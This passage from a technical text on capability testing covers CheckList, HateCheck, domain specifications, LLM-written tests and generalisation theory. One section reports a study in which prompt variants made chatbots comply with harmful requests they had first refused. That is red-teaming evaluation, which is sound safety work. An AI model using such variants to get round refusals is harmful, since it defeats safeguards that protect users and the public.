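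Adding "I loved the kettle", labelled positive, is enough to exclude this classifier. Held-out accuracy may exclude it too, although a model that always answered "positive" would score 95% at a shop where 95% of reviews were positive. A more troublesome model works normally on most text and gives a fixed answer only on sentences that resemble the tests. Ribeiro and colleagues saw something close to this in their fairness tests, which the commercial services passed by labelling every sentence of the form "I am a black woman" neutral. The researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. A service could label all these short statements neutral and still treat the same words differently in a long complaint. Luz de Araujo and Roth found a severe form of the problem when they gave models already trained on ordinary data a second round of training on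 test cases alone. Some of these models passed the tests but failed badly on ordinary data.

The rule that negation reverses the sentiment, h(y) = 1 − y, has a different weakness, because it holds for "The pan is good" but not for every sentence. A customer who writes "The pan is not terrible" has not called it good, but if a classifier gives "The pan is terrible" a probability of 0.05, the rule requires 0.95 for the negated version. "The lid is blue" expresses no opinion, and neither does "The lid is not blue". The rule therefore counts sensible answers as failures. It also favours a crude model that reverses its prediction whenever a sentence contains "not". Such a model passes on short sentences but classifies "This pan is not only good, it is cheap" as a complaint.

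Researchers have weakened the rule in several ways, but each version accepts a different kind of error. Ribeiro and colleagues accept either "positive" or "neutral" for "The food is not poor", so a model can pass while treating this faint praise as strong praise. They also test whether a negated neutral statement stays neutral, and the five models failed this test between 39.6% and 98.4% of the time. In Cho and colleagues' catalogue, the relation for adding a negation to a sentiment input requires only that the output change. This is more likely to hold for English, but a model could satisfy it by rating "not good" higher than "good". The shop would probably do best to replace the general rule with separate tests that require a specific label for negated praise and accept a range of probabilities for negated criticism.

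A test that swaps gender words can miss gender bias, and better labels cannot fix this. The developers replace "she" with "he" and "wife" with "husband", and require the prediction to stay the same. If a review is written as (a, z), where a is the gendered words and z is everything else, the test requires f(a, z) = f(a′, z), where a′ is the swapped words. Any classifier that depends only on z passes, but z can carry much of the same information about gender. Suppose that 20% of reviews by women and 2% of reviews by men mention a knitting club, and that the classifier marks all of these reviews as negative. It passes every swap, because the swaps don't remove the knitting club, but it marks down women's reviews for this reason ten times as often as men's. The kidney model had the same weakness after its developers removed the time stamps, since the pattern of lab tests still revealed the hour.

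The swap shows that the classifier does not directly use the words on the list. If the developers wanted it to treat men's and women's reviews equally, they would also have to compare its errors on reviews that men and women actually wrote, which again requires labels.

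## How domain knowledge becomes test data

The kitchenware shop's developers tested negation because they knew it matters. They might not have thought of customers who give five stars and then list the products' faults. To test a behaviour, someone has to notice that it matters, describe it, and turn the description into inputs with the correct expected answers. Knowledge can get lost or distorted at each step.

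### Where capabilities come from

Some capabilities come from theory. Linguists know that verbs such as "refuse" and "doubt" can reverse the opinion in the words that follow, and that "this would have been a great pan" means the pan was not great. Yang and colleagues took eight such capabilities from an earlier study of sentiment analysis and applied them to product reviews.

Other tests come from the product's requirements. If the shop promises the hotel chain that a guest's nationality will not affect how the classifier treats a review, the developers have an invariance to test. They can also watch people do the task by hand. An employee who has sorted complaints for years may skip to the last sentence of a long review, and might never mention the habit if asked to explain the job. Finally, the developers can read reviews that the classifier got wrong, guess what they have in common, and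 write new cases to check the guess. This method finds only problems that have already occurred in the shop's collected data.

Most of these methods take a lot of work from experts or paid crowd workers. According to Yang and colleagues, developers also tend to apply them unsystematically, without the interview techniques that software engineers use to find out what a system should do.

### From interviews to test cases

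Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues built *HateCheck* (2020), a test suite for models that detect hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. They began by reviewing earlier research for types of hate and known model errors. For example, they included negation because models had struggled with sentences such as "I don't hate trans people".

HateCheck draws partly on interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, but they had long experience with moderation systems, and most had been targets of online hate. The interviewers usually started with open questions about online hate. They then asked what moderation systems get wrong and what an ideal system could do, and turned the recurring themes into functionalities.

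Several interviewees complained that systems flag people who repeat a hateful message in order to condemn it. One said that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out", and the system picks that up. The researchers turned this complaint into two functionalities, one for condemnations that quote the hateful message and one for those that refer to it directly, and labelled all the test cases non-hateful. Two BERT models and Perspective, a commercial system from Google Jigsaw, wrongly flagged between 67% and 84% of the condemnations that contained a quotation. A second commercial system, SiftNinja, got 80% of them right, but it missed 92% of the plainest expressions of hatred, so it did well here mainly because it flagged so little.

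HateCheck drew 59 candidate functionalities from the reading and the interviews and kept 29. It dropped those that depended on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those for which the interviewees and the literature did not broadly agree on the right label. It left out humour for lack of agreement, since whether a joke is hateful is, in one interviewee's words, "a value judgment thing". Because of this requirement for clear labels, a model can pass every test in HateCheck however it classifies jokes, which may be among the hardest cases for a human moderator.

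Eighteen of the 29 functionalities cover ways of expressing hate, and eleven cover harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case slightly alters a hateful one, for example by changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". A model that gives every input the same label therefore cannot pass both kinds of test.

The team wrote 460 templates with a slot for a group or a slur. These yielded 3,495 cases, with equal numbers for each of seven protected groups, and the team wrote another 406 cases one by one. Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, with five annotators checking each case. On 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these cases and all others from the same templates, 173 in total, because removing only the disputed ones would have left some groups with fewer cases than others. The finished suite has 3,728 cases.

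### Deriving a specification of "pedestrian"

Interviews work best when experts can put what they know into words. Drivers easily recognise a pedestrian but would find it hard to define the word. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out a person in a wheelchair. The white paper treats finding an unambiguous definition as an open problem and concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification.

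Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, tried to extract the missing definition from books and photographs. They searched Google Books for words that often occur within four words of "pedestrian", and kept the 135 whose usage was most similar to that of "pedestrian". A program then turned many of these words into short statements based on their part of speech. This produced a useful statement from the noun "wheelchair", "pedestrian has-a wheelchair", but a wrong one from the noun "motorist", "pedestrian has-a motorist".

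For the photographs, they took 52,010 images from five public datasets and ran software that detects objects and names the relations between them. The software produced statements about pedestrians carrying umbrellas, riding horses and walking on snow. They looked for statements that matched images in other datasets but none in CityPersons, a collection of street scenes. They then added 2,797 images showing the missing variants, mostly for training and the rest for validation and testing. As a control, they added the same number of images picked at random from the same sources.

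The scores below are the mean average precision of a detector called Darknet-53. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most pedestrians, draws few false boxes and places its boxes accurately.

| Training data | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| With randomly chosen images | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| With images chosen by the specification | 0.22 | 0.27 |

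On the test images, adding random images accounts for 0.10 of the total gain of 0.12, and using the specification to choose them accounts for the other 0.02. (The paper's text puts the benefit of random images at about 0.01, which does not match its charts.) The paper describes only one training run for each version, so a different random seed might have erased the 0.02 difference. Nearly half of the test images came from the same collections as the added images, so adding any images from those collections would have made the training data more like the test data. The experiment is better evidence for adding varied images than for using a specification to choose them.

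*A multi-level semantic web for hard-to-specify domain concept*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021), reports a much larger effect from a single missing variant. The team found no wheelchairs in four of the five datasets they examined. They added 608 images of people in wheelchairs to a detector's training data and tested it on 106 new ones. Mean average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half, rose from 0.249 to 0.934. On ordinary photographs, the score stayed at 0.630.

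Some of this jump probably comes from how the researchers drew the boxes. They drew the correct box around the person and the wheelchair together, but the original detector had learned to box only the person. Its recall on the wheelchair images was already 0.87, and the larger change was in precision, which rose from 0.15 to 0.76. The team had many other statements about pedestrians but tried only this one, because collecting and labelling the images by hand took so much work.

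### Producing the test cases

Turning an abstract capability into concrete cases is called instantiation. Developers can fill in templates, transform inputs they already have, collect or write new ones, or select a slice of existing data.

Templates produce the most cases for the least work. The sentiment suite that Ribeiro and colleagues released with CheckList has about 68,000 minimum functionality tests, and Luz de Araujo and Roth report that all of them came from templates. But cases made from templates are repetitive. The shop's 60 sentences about negated praise use only three ways of negating, so a classifier that misreads one of them fails 20 cases, and none of the 60 tests a fourth. Adding product names to the template would produce more cases but no new ways of negating.

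Transformed inputs keep more of the variety of real text. The same suite contains about 17,000 invariance and directional tests, including altered versions of unlabelled tweets about airlines. But a transformation can change more than the developer intended. In an example from Luz de Araujo and Roth, a reading comprehension model answers questions by marking the first and last words of the answer in a text. If the text is "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York" and the question is where Paul travelled to, the model should mark "New York". Replacing "Chicago" with "Los Angeles" shifts every later word by one position, so the old positions now mark "to New". A model that correctly marks "New York" in both versions gives different positions, and a test that compares positions would count a correct answer as a violation.

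When existing data lack the behaviour altogether, testers have to create new inputs. This is usually the most laborious option, as HateCheck's annotation and the 608 wheelchair images show. Language models can now write inputs with very little human labour, but each input still needs an expected answer. For programming exercises, *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) took the answers from a practice website's own judging program. Three language models wrote inputs for 2,347 of the website's problems, including some deliberately invalid inputs. The judging program rejected the invalid inputs and returned the correct output for the valid ones, so the language models did not have to supply the answers.

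The shop has no program for judging reviews, so if a language model writes "Well, that's the last kettle I'll ever need to buy", a person has to decide whether the customer is delighted with the kettle or fed up with kettles.

Slicing costs almost nothing, since both the inputs and the labels already exist. Yang and colleagues used it for all eight of their capabilities, and say that they discarded other methods because these required much more manual effort. They defined each slice by a list of keywords, and the sizes varied enormously:

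| Capability | Some of the keywords | Share of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | not, n't | 51.6% |
| Amplifiers | really, very, extremely | 48.8% |
| Comparison | better, worse, than | 16.6% |
| Words that reverse an opinion | refuse, deny, doubt | 4.5% |
| Modality | would have, could have, should have | 3.6% |

The small slices can be more informative than the negation slice, but their accuracy estimates are noisier. At the shop, a slice with 3.6% of the 5,000 held-out reviews contains 180 reviews. For a model that gets 95% of them right, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the full set. A slice can't be made if the data contain no relevant examples, as with wheelchairs in four of the five pedestrian datasets.

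### Faults in test suites

The negation slice was uninformative partly because "negation" covers so much. It includes "not good", double negatives, and sentences negated by "hardly" or "never", and a model may handle some of these and not others. Narrower capabilities make faults easier to identify but are harder to reuse. Yang and colleagues point out that "cold" is praise for a refrigerator but not for a thermos. The kitchenware shop could easily sell both, so a test that labels "cold" as positive would be correct for only some of its products. Its hotel customers would mostly use the word to complain about their rooms.

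*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the English HateCheck suite to ten languages. It omits the tests for reclaimed slurs and for slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

A wrong expected label does more damage because it rewards the wrong model. Ribeiro and colleagues' suite for detecting duplicate questions labelled pairs such as "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. Luz de Araujo and Roth thought the label was accidental and changed it to "not duplicates". Under the original label, a model that understood the questions would have failed, while one that ignored word order would have passed. All the pairs came from templates, so one mistake reversed what the whole functionality tested.

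Labeling errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a suite of 1,000 two-label cases has 30 wrong labels. A classifier that answers 70% of all the cases correctly will show about 312 failures, of which 21, or 7%, will come from wrong labels. A classifier that answers 99% correctly will show about 39 failures, of which 30 will come from wrong labels. Its developers would spend most of their time investigating sentences that it had classified correctly.

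Omissions are harder to find because nothing in a suite shows what its makers forgot. Luz de Araujo and Roth note that the sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but not whether changing an organisation's name does. They describe the tested functionalities as a subset of a hypothetical set of all the behaviours that matter. Nobody can write out that full set, so nobody can calculate what percentage of it a suite covers. Coverage can still be measured against a list that somebody else has written.

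### Coverage of published safety claims

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) took safety claims from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how a released model behaves and how they evaluated it. They used the sections on self-harm, violence and bias in the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Three researchers reviewed 178 candidate sentences and selected 56 claims by majority vote.

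An outsider could test 29 of the 56 claims by prompting the model. Eighteen of the other 27 were about internal behaviour that users cannot observe or evaluations they cannot repeat, and six were about one component separately from the rest of the system. For the last three, the researchers could not think of a prompt whose answer would objectively confirm or contradict the claim.

They then took 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and judged which claims each prompt would test. The prompts tested 17 of the 29 testable claims. The other 12 had no relevant prompts, even though all three subject areas had some, so a benchmark can cover every subject area and still miss much of what a developer has promised. Another benchmark might have covered different claims.

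Finally, the team ran variants of the prompts on both models. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to comply after refusing the original request. Human reviewers checked all 312 and confirmed the 19 in which the variant kept the harmful intent of the original request and the model actually complied. Only 88 of the 312 flagged variants kept the original intent, compared with 134 of 150 variants sampled from the whole set.

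This pattern is expected when some labels are wrong and genuine failures are rare. The models refused more than 95% of the original prompts, and most of the flagged cases were faulty tests or misread answers. Checking a random sample of tests can therefore make the reported failures seem much more reliable than they are. The 19 confirmed failures still mattered because they contradicted six of the nine claims that had a suitable prompt and could properly be tested by looking for a refusal. There may be more failures, since people checked only the cases the classifiers had flagged.

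### Language models as authors of tests

Because eliciting knowledge from people is laborious, developers may skip the specification and ask a language model for a thorough set of tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) examines what this loses in ordinary programming. One model wrote small functions from short requests, and another wrote tests for them. In the baseline condition, the second model saw only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other condition, it also saw a specification divided into rules and wrote one test per rule. Both conditions had the same number of tests, and a hand-written suite that no model saw was used to determine which functions were faulty.

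The tests written rule by rule caught all 30 faulty functions in the team's main comparison. When the model received the same specification as a plain paragraph, its tests caught 27. When it planned its tests carefully but had no specification, they caught two. One function, for example, restricts a number to a range, and the request did not make clear what should happen if the lower limit is above the upper one. The baseline tests also rejected 33% of the correct functions, while the rule-by-rule tests rejected none.

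The content of the specification evidently mattered much more than its layout, and doubling the number of tests hardly helped. Haeri and Ghelichi wrote these tasks themselves and chose functions with edge cases that are easy to forget, which favours a tester who has been told about them. But the gap was even wider on six tasks based on published standards, such as the check digit in a book's ISBN, where the rule-by-rule tests caught every fault and the baseline tests caught 32%. On algorithmic problems with complete descriptions, the specification made no difference. Reviews are probably more like the functions with easily forgotten edge cases. A language model can write fifty examples of hotel guests mentioning refunds as praise if the prompt says that this happens, but it may not produce any otherwise.

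Chen and colleagues tested whether language models can write the specification itself. They gave 15 models a description of a programming task and asked for two small programs, one to recognise legal inputs and one to check whether an output is right. A specification passed if it accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one. The best pass rate was 48.6% on self-contained problems and 20.2% on issues from real software projects. The models date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

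In one of the failures, the task was to replace every full stop in an internet address with a full stop in square brackets. The specification correctly described the replacement but also required the result to contain no full stops, so it rejected every right answer. Running it on one known solution would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, the shop can first try any test that a language model writes for it on a few reviews whose meaning nobody disputes.

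## The argument that capability tests improve generalisation

In Kästner's version of the hypothesis, capability tests could guide a model away from shortcuts and towards reasoning more like a person's, which would make it less brittle when its training data were unrepresentative. Kästner adds that this "may even help" with out-of-distribution data. For the kitchenware shop, the argument has to lead from a set of equally accurate classifiers to fewer mistakes on hotel reviews, and it needs four premises:

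- The existence premise: some models in F*, the set of models with near-optimal risk on the training distribution, use the structure the developers intend, such as the way "not" acts on the words after it.
- The discrimination premise: the tests separate those models from the rest of F*.
- The reachability premise: developers can obtain such a model, either by selecting among trained models or by training on the tests.
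- The persistence premise: the intended structure still determines the labels in the new distribution.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

### A condition on the models that pass

Let r(f) be the failure rate of model f on the test suite, and τ the highest failure rate the developers will accept. They keep the set

S_τ = {f ∈ F* : r(f) ≤ τ}

Let Q be the new distribution, here hotel reviews, and R_Q(f) the expected loss of f on it. The random seed picks a model from F*, so without the tests the shop can expect the average of R_Q over the models its pipeline produces. With the tests, it can expect the average over those that pass. If a is the share that pass, the overall average is a times the average for the passing models plus (1 − a) times the average for the failing ones, and therefore

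E[R_Q] − E[R_Q | pass] = (1 − a) × (E[R_Q | fail] − E[R_Q | pass])

The left side is the shop's gain from testing. It is positive exactly when models that pass do better on hotel reviews, on average, than models that fail. The gain is small if nearly every model passes, however good the test is.

This condition is weaker than the four premises. Passing models might do better for a reason unrelated to negation, such as some training runs going better than others in every respect, and the shop would still benefit. But the condition concerns an average, so it guarantees nothing about the particular model the shop deploys. A guarantee would require every model in S_τ to have a low R_Q, and S_τ normally still contains an enormous number of models.

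The size of the gain depends on how often the tested capability matters. Suppose the classifiers differ only on reviews that can be labelled reliably only by handling negation correctly. Some classifiers get 95% of these right, and the others guess and get 50%. If such reviews make up 0.4% of kitchenware reviews, the two kinds of classifier differ by 0.18 percentage points in accuracy, which is less than the 0.3-point standard error of the shop's held-out accuracy, so the shop can't see the difference. If they make up 10% of hotel reviews, the difference is 4.5 points. The argument therefore needs a capability that rarely matters in the training distribution but matters fairly often in the new one. If it mattered often in the training distribution, held-out accuracy would already reveal which classifiers have it.

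### A thousand classifiers

An invented example shows how effective a short test can be. A shop has 1,000 equally accurate classifiers, of which 10 handle negation and 990 guess. Each test pair consists of a plain sentence and its negation, and a classifier passes the pair if it labels both correctly. The classifiers that handle negation pass each pair with probability 0.95, and the guessers pass with probability 0.5, independently across pairs. The shop keeps every classifier that passes at least 16 of 20 pairs.

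A classifier that handles negation meets this requirement with probability 0.997, and a guesser meets it with probability 0.0059. In a second version of the example, 100 of the 990 guessers use a shortcut instead. They reverse their answer whenever they find the word "not", and on these simple sentences they also pass each pair with probability 0.95.

| Kind of classifier | Expected to pass, without the shortcut | Expected to pass, with the shortcut |
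|---|---|---|
| Handles negation | 9.97 of 10 | 9.97 of 10 |
| Guesses | 5.85 of 990 | 5.26 of 890 |
| Spots the word "not" | none exist | 99.7 of 100 |
| Share of passing classifiers that handle negation | 63% | 9% |

Without the shortcut, twenty pairs raise the share of good classifiers from 1% to 63%. If good classifiers are 4.5 points more accurate on hotel reviews, the shop's expected error falls by about 2.8 points. With the shortcut, the expected error falls by only about a third of a point, assuming the shortcut does no better than guessing on the negations hotel guests actually write.

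More tests of the same kind would solve the problem only if no shortcut exists. With 40 pairs and a requirement of 32, the share of good classifiers rises from 63% to 99% without a shortcut, but only from 8.7% to 9.1% with one. Adding still more pairs can't raise it above 9.1%, because the 10 good classifiers and the 100 that use the shortcut pass equally often. If the developers think of the shortcut, they can add 20 pairs with sentences such as "not only good but cheap", on which the shortcut passes half the time. Also requiring 16 of these 20 raises the share to about 94%.

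The independence assumption also makes the test look better than it is. If all twenty pairs come from one template, a guesser may effectively guess once and repeat its answer, so half the guessers pass every pair. If the good classifiers also pass either every pair or none, they make up about 2% of the classifiers that pass the test.

### Whether F* contains an intended model

The main reason to accept the existence premise comes from D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification. They point out that, without structural conflict, a model can use the intended features and still be as accurate as one that uses a shortcut.

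The computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa's work in the 1990s on learning from hints adds some support. A hint is a known property of the function f that a model is meant to learn. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) formally defines it as a subset of functions that includes f, so a hint is a test that f passes and that can also be applied to other functions. A capability test with correct expectations fits this definition. In *How Hints Affect Learning*, Abu-Mostafa contrasted hints with regularisation, which restricts a model to simpler functions so that it will not overfit. Regularisation doesn't use known facts about f, so it may exclude f by accident. Hints can't exclude f, however many are combined, so if the unrestricted model could express f, the restricted one still can.

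But the formula may be unable to express it. Consider a classifier that gives every word a fixed score and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. Adding "not" to "the pan is good" has to lower the total, while adding it to "the lid will leak" has to raise it. A single score for "not" can't do both, so no setting of the parameters handles both sentences, although some may do very well on kitchenware reviews. Abu-Mostafa observed that if no hypothesis can satisfy all the hints at once, none can reproduce f exactly.

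Modern networks are flexible enough that this is rarely the problem. Structural conflict is a more serious objection, because the intended model is then outside F*. Filtering F* with capability tests would leave either no models or only models that pass for the wrong reasons.

### How much a finite suite can reveal

Twenty pairs suffice in the thousand-classifier example because the good models and the guessers differ on a large share of the test pairs. In some classes of functions, any two different functions are guaranteed to differ on a large share of inputs. For example, a parity function indicates whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a wrong one has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty random tests.

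Most classes are less convenient. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, proved that black-box tests can't in general certify a rule over all the inputs it covers. They considered models whose inputs are strings of n bits and asked how many tests an evaluator needs to estimate the number of inputs on which the model fails. If the evaluator makes T tests and

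T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2)

then no procedure can estimate the number of failures to within M with probability 2/3 for every model in the class. The result holds even when the evaluator chooses each test in the light of earlier answers.

The proof compares a flawless model with one that fails on a hidden run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs. Under the inequality, the tests hit this run with a probability of at most one in four. If they miss it, the evaluator sees a perfect record for both models, and any number it reports will be off by more than M for one of them. With 30-bit inputs, of which there are about a billion, and a million tests, the run can be 267 inputs long. Considering only simple models does not help much, because a model needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is in the run. The argument can still apply when the evaluator makes more tests than the model has components.

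This theorem is a weaker objection to the discrimination premise than it looks. If all inputs are equally likely, 267 failures in a billion hardly matter, and random sampling would correctly put the failure rate near zero. Using the suite to select models also doesn't require it to certify them, only that models that pass do better on average than models that fail. The theorem becomes relevant when inputs that the suite missed make up much of the new distribution, as they would if hotel guests had a way of expressing negation that kitchenware customers never use. The word-spotting shortcut seems more troublesome in practice because it doesn't depend on such bad luck. It is a simple rule that agrees with the training data, and training tends to find such rules.

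### Reaching a model that passes

If 1% of the classifiers a training pipeline produces handle negation, developers who train ten have about a 90% chance of getting none that do. They would have to train about 300 to have a 95% chance of getting at least one, which would be too expensive for a large model. Selecting models by their test results therefore works only when good models are reasonably common. Otherwise, developers have to use the tests in training.

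Abu-Mostafa's 1992 paper set out how to do so with any training method that works by gradually reducing an error. He gave each hint its own error on a single example, and three of his hints closely match the three types of capability test. Here g is the model during training, and x′ is the second input in a pair:

| Hint | Error on one example | Matching capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Known values of f | (g(x) − f(x))² | Minimum functionality |
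| Invariance, f(x) = f(x′) | (g(x) − g(x′))² | Invariance |
| Monotonicity, f(x) ≤ f(x′) | (g(x) − g(x′))² if g(x) > g(x′), otherwise 0 | Directional expectation |

He also described an approximation hint, which requires only that f(x) lie in some range. It would suit negated criticism such as "not terrible".

Training can reduce the weighted sum Σ α_m E_m, where E_m is the average error on hint m, α_m is how much that hint matters, and the labelled examples count as hint 0. Instead of weighting the errors, developers can show the model more examples of the more important hints, or always train next on the hint with the largest current error. The idea has recently returned in image classification, where *Generative Hints* (2025) enforces invariances, such as invariance to horizontal flips, through an extra loss on unlabelled artificial images, while ordinary data augmentation handles the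 labelled images.

Abu-Mostafa did not expect training to reach zero error on all the hints at once. Parameters that achieve this may exist but be too hard to find, because the computer can't search every setting. Training then over-learns some hints at the expense of others, depending largely on the weights chosen for the hints. He measured the quality of an algorithm by how likely it is to make the hint errors nearly as small as they can be in a reasonable time, and the quality of the hints by how reliably small hint errors predict a small error on f itself. An excellent algorithm can therefore reduce the errors on a poor set of hints to zero and still leave a large error on f. Training on the negation pairs could have this result by producing the word-spotting shortcut, but experiments would have to show whether it tends to.

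### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

Learning theory shows that knowing facts about a task reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given error. Most of the field's theorems concern this number.

The theory of learning from unlabelled data defines the compatibility χ(f, x) as a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a model f fits some belief about the task at an input x. If the belief is that place names don't matter, χ can be 1 when f gives the same label to a review and a copy with a different place name, and 0 otherwise. The unlabelled error rate is one minus the average of χ. With this choice of χ, it equals the failure rate of an invariance test on reviews drawn from the training distribution.

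Suppose the formula can express N models, one of which makes no errors and is perfectly compatible, and let N_ε be the number whose unlabelled error rate is at most ε. Take

(1/ε)(ln N + ln(2/δ)) unlabelled examples and (1/ε)(ln N_ε + ln(2/δ)) labelled ones.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that makes no mistake on either sample has an error of at most ε. A model whose unlabelled error rate exceeds ε passes n checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). The first sample is large enough that these probabilities, summed over all N models, total at most δ/2. Only N_ε candidates then remain, and the labelled sample eliminates the inaccurate ones by the same argument.

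With a million models, a thousand of them compatible with the invariance, and ε and δ both set to 0.05, the learner needs about 212 labelled reviews and 350 unlabelled ones. Without the invariance, it would need about 336 labelled reviews. The invariance reduces the number of labelled reviews only by shrinking N to N_ε, so it doesn't help if nearly every model satisfies it.

Formulas with continuous parameters express infinitely many models, so theorists replace ln N with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. The number of labelled examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε. *Hints and the VC Dimension* (Abu-Mostafa, 1993) analyses how a hint changes this dimension. It also derives a separate VC dimension for the hint itself, which estimates how many examples of the hint a learner needs to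 learn it. *Invariance Hints and the VC Dimension* (Fyfe, 1992) studies how far examples of an invariance can replace labelled examples. The extent depends on the VC dimensions involved, and Fyfe's simulations confirmed, at least in simple cases, that such examples help.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives much sharper results for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. For example, turning each of 1,000 upright photographs to four positions gives 4,000 images. A network flexible enough to label these images in any way has a VC dimension of 4,000 on them. But if turning a photograph never changes its label, the label for one position determines the labels for all four, and the relevant dimension is 1,000.

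They define two such reduced dimensions. VC_ao counts at most one image from each group of rotations. VC_o does the same but considers only models that give every rotation of a counted image the same label. If the formula can express a model that is right on all the original and rotated images, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, the labelled examples needed for error ε are

- on the order of VCdim/ε for ordinary training, in the general bound;
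- at most on the order of VC_ao/ε for data augmentation;
- on the order of VC_o/ε for the best possible method.

Augmentation performs worse than the best method because it applies the invariance only to the training examples, whereas the best method also applies it to each new image it classifies.

Shao and colleagues also proved that a learner can't always discover the invariance from data. For any class of models, there is a set of transformations with VC_ao at most 5 for which every algorithm that doesn't know the transformations still needs on the order of VCdim/ε examples. The construction divides the inputs into two groups with one label each. A learner that knows the groups needs one labelled example from each, while one that doesn't has to guess the label of every input it hasn't seen. This result is a strong theoretical argument for using domain knowledge.

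However, this is an argument for saving labels, and the shop already has plenty. All these theorems bound the error on the distribution that supplied the training data, where every model in F* already has a low error, so they are no basis for preferring one member of F* to another. The theorems are restricted to that distribution because their proofs depend on a random sample carrying information about the population it came from. A sample of kitchenware reviews has no such link to hotel reviews.

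Abu-Mostafa's framework almost explicitly rules out the out-of-distribution use. He measured error on f over the distribution of the inputs, and he required any model with zero error on f to have zero error on every hint, so that no hint could exclude a perfect model. A capability test helps with underspecification precisely when it breaks this requirement. For example, if negation never decided a label in the kitchenware reviews, a model that ignores "not" could be perfect on them, but the shop wants its negation test to exclude that model.

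### From kitchenware to hotels

One simple guarantee does reach a new distribution. Suppose that Q consists of reviews from P with their place names changed, that the change never affects the true label, and that f changes its answer in a share r of cases. If f is wrong on an altered review, then either it was wrong on the original or its answer changed. Counting each mistake as a loss of 1, this gives

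R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + r

A classifier with a 5% error rate and a 2% failure rate on the invariance test is therefore wrong on at most 7% of the altered reviews. The shop could rely on this bound if it expanded from Leeds to Cardiff and nothing else about its customers changed. The bound does not extend to hotel reviews, because they differ from kettle reviews in more than a few replaced words.

For a general Q, let h be a model that uses the intended structure, and let D_Q(f, h) be the share of inputs from Q on which f and h disagree. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

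R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h) + D_Q(f, h)

R_Q(h) is small if the persistence premise holds. There is good reason to think it holds for negation, because hotel guests and kettle buyers use the same grammar. A capability suite is meant to keep D_Q(f, h) small. High held-out accuracy ensures that f and h rarely disagree on kitchenware reviews, but they may disagree constantly on hotel reviews, as they would if f were the "refund" model.

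Either term alone can ruin the result. Hotel guests might write the same sentences as fridge buyers but mean the opposite by "cold", so that f and h agree perfectly and are both wrong. Or h might be right about every hotel review, while f passes all the tests but differs from h on untested constructions.

Without further assumptions, no procedure avoids this. Let u be the share of hotel reviews that appear in neither the training data nor the tests. Imagine two worlds with the same reviews and the same labels on everything the developers have seen, but opposite labels on every unseen hotel review. The developers have the same data in both worlds, so they end up with the same classifier. It gets each unseen review right in one world and wrong in the other, so its errors on these reviews add up to u across the two worlds, and its error rate is at least u/2 in one of them. If 80% of hotel reviews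 are new, that error rate is at least 40%. More tests on other sentences would not change this, and neither would a million unlabelled hotel reviews, because the texts are the same in both worlds.

Nobody believes in the second world, but we rule it out using a belief about how hotel reviews relate to kitchenware reviews, which the data can't supply. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) starts from this point and calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task. Arjovsky argues that researchers should look for assumptions weak enough to be roughly true in real problems but strong enough for some algorithm to benefit from them.

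Capability tests seem to run into the second difficulty more than the first. It is very safe to assume that "not" works the same way in hotel reviews as in kitchenware reviews, but this settles the label of only a modest share of hotel reviews. A classifier can handle "not" correctly and still misclassify a review that mentions bedbugs. The suite would be much more valuable if models that handle negation, comparisons and changes of opinion also tended to cope with unfamiliar vocabulary, but nothing in the theory supports this stronger assumption.

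Developers who know the new distribution in advance can measure performance on it directly. Wu and colleagues worked out how many tests this takes when there are m known distributions and the evaluator wants the error on each to within ε. In the worst case the number grows as m/ε². If the distributions overlap, the evaluator can draw from one shared pool and reweight the results, and then

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

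tests are enough, up to a constant factor, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. V measures how poorly the best shared pool covers the distribution it fits worst. It is 0 if all the distributions are identical, and 9 for ten distributions with no inputs in common, where the pool saves nothing.

A practical objection to the whole argument is that the shop would probably learn more from 200 hotel reviews than from a suite of negation tests, if it can get the reviews and pay someone to label them. With those reviews, it can estimate the accuracy of a 90%-accurate classifier with a standard error of about 2 points. The tests are most useful before such reviews exist, or for behaviour so rare that 200 reviews would hardly include it.

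### When the constraint is wrong

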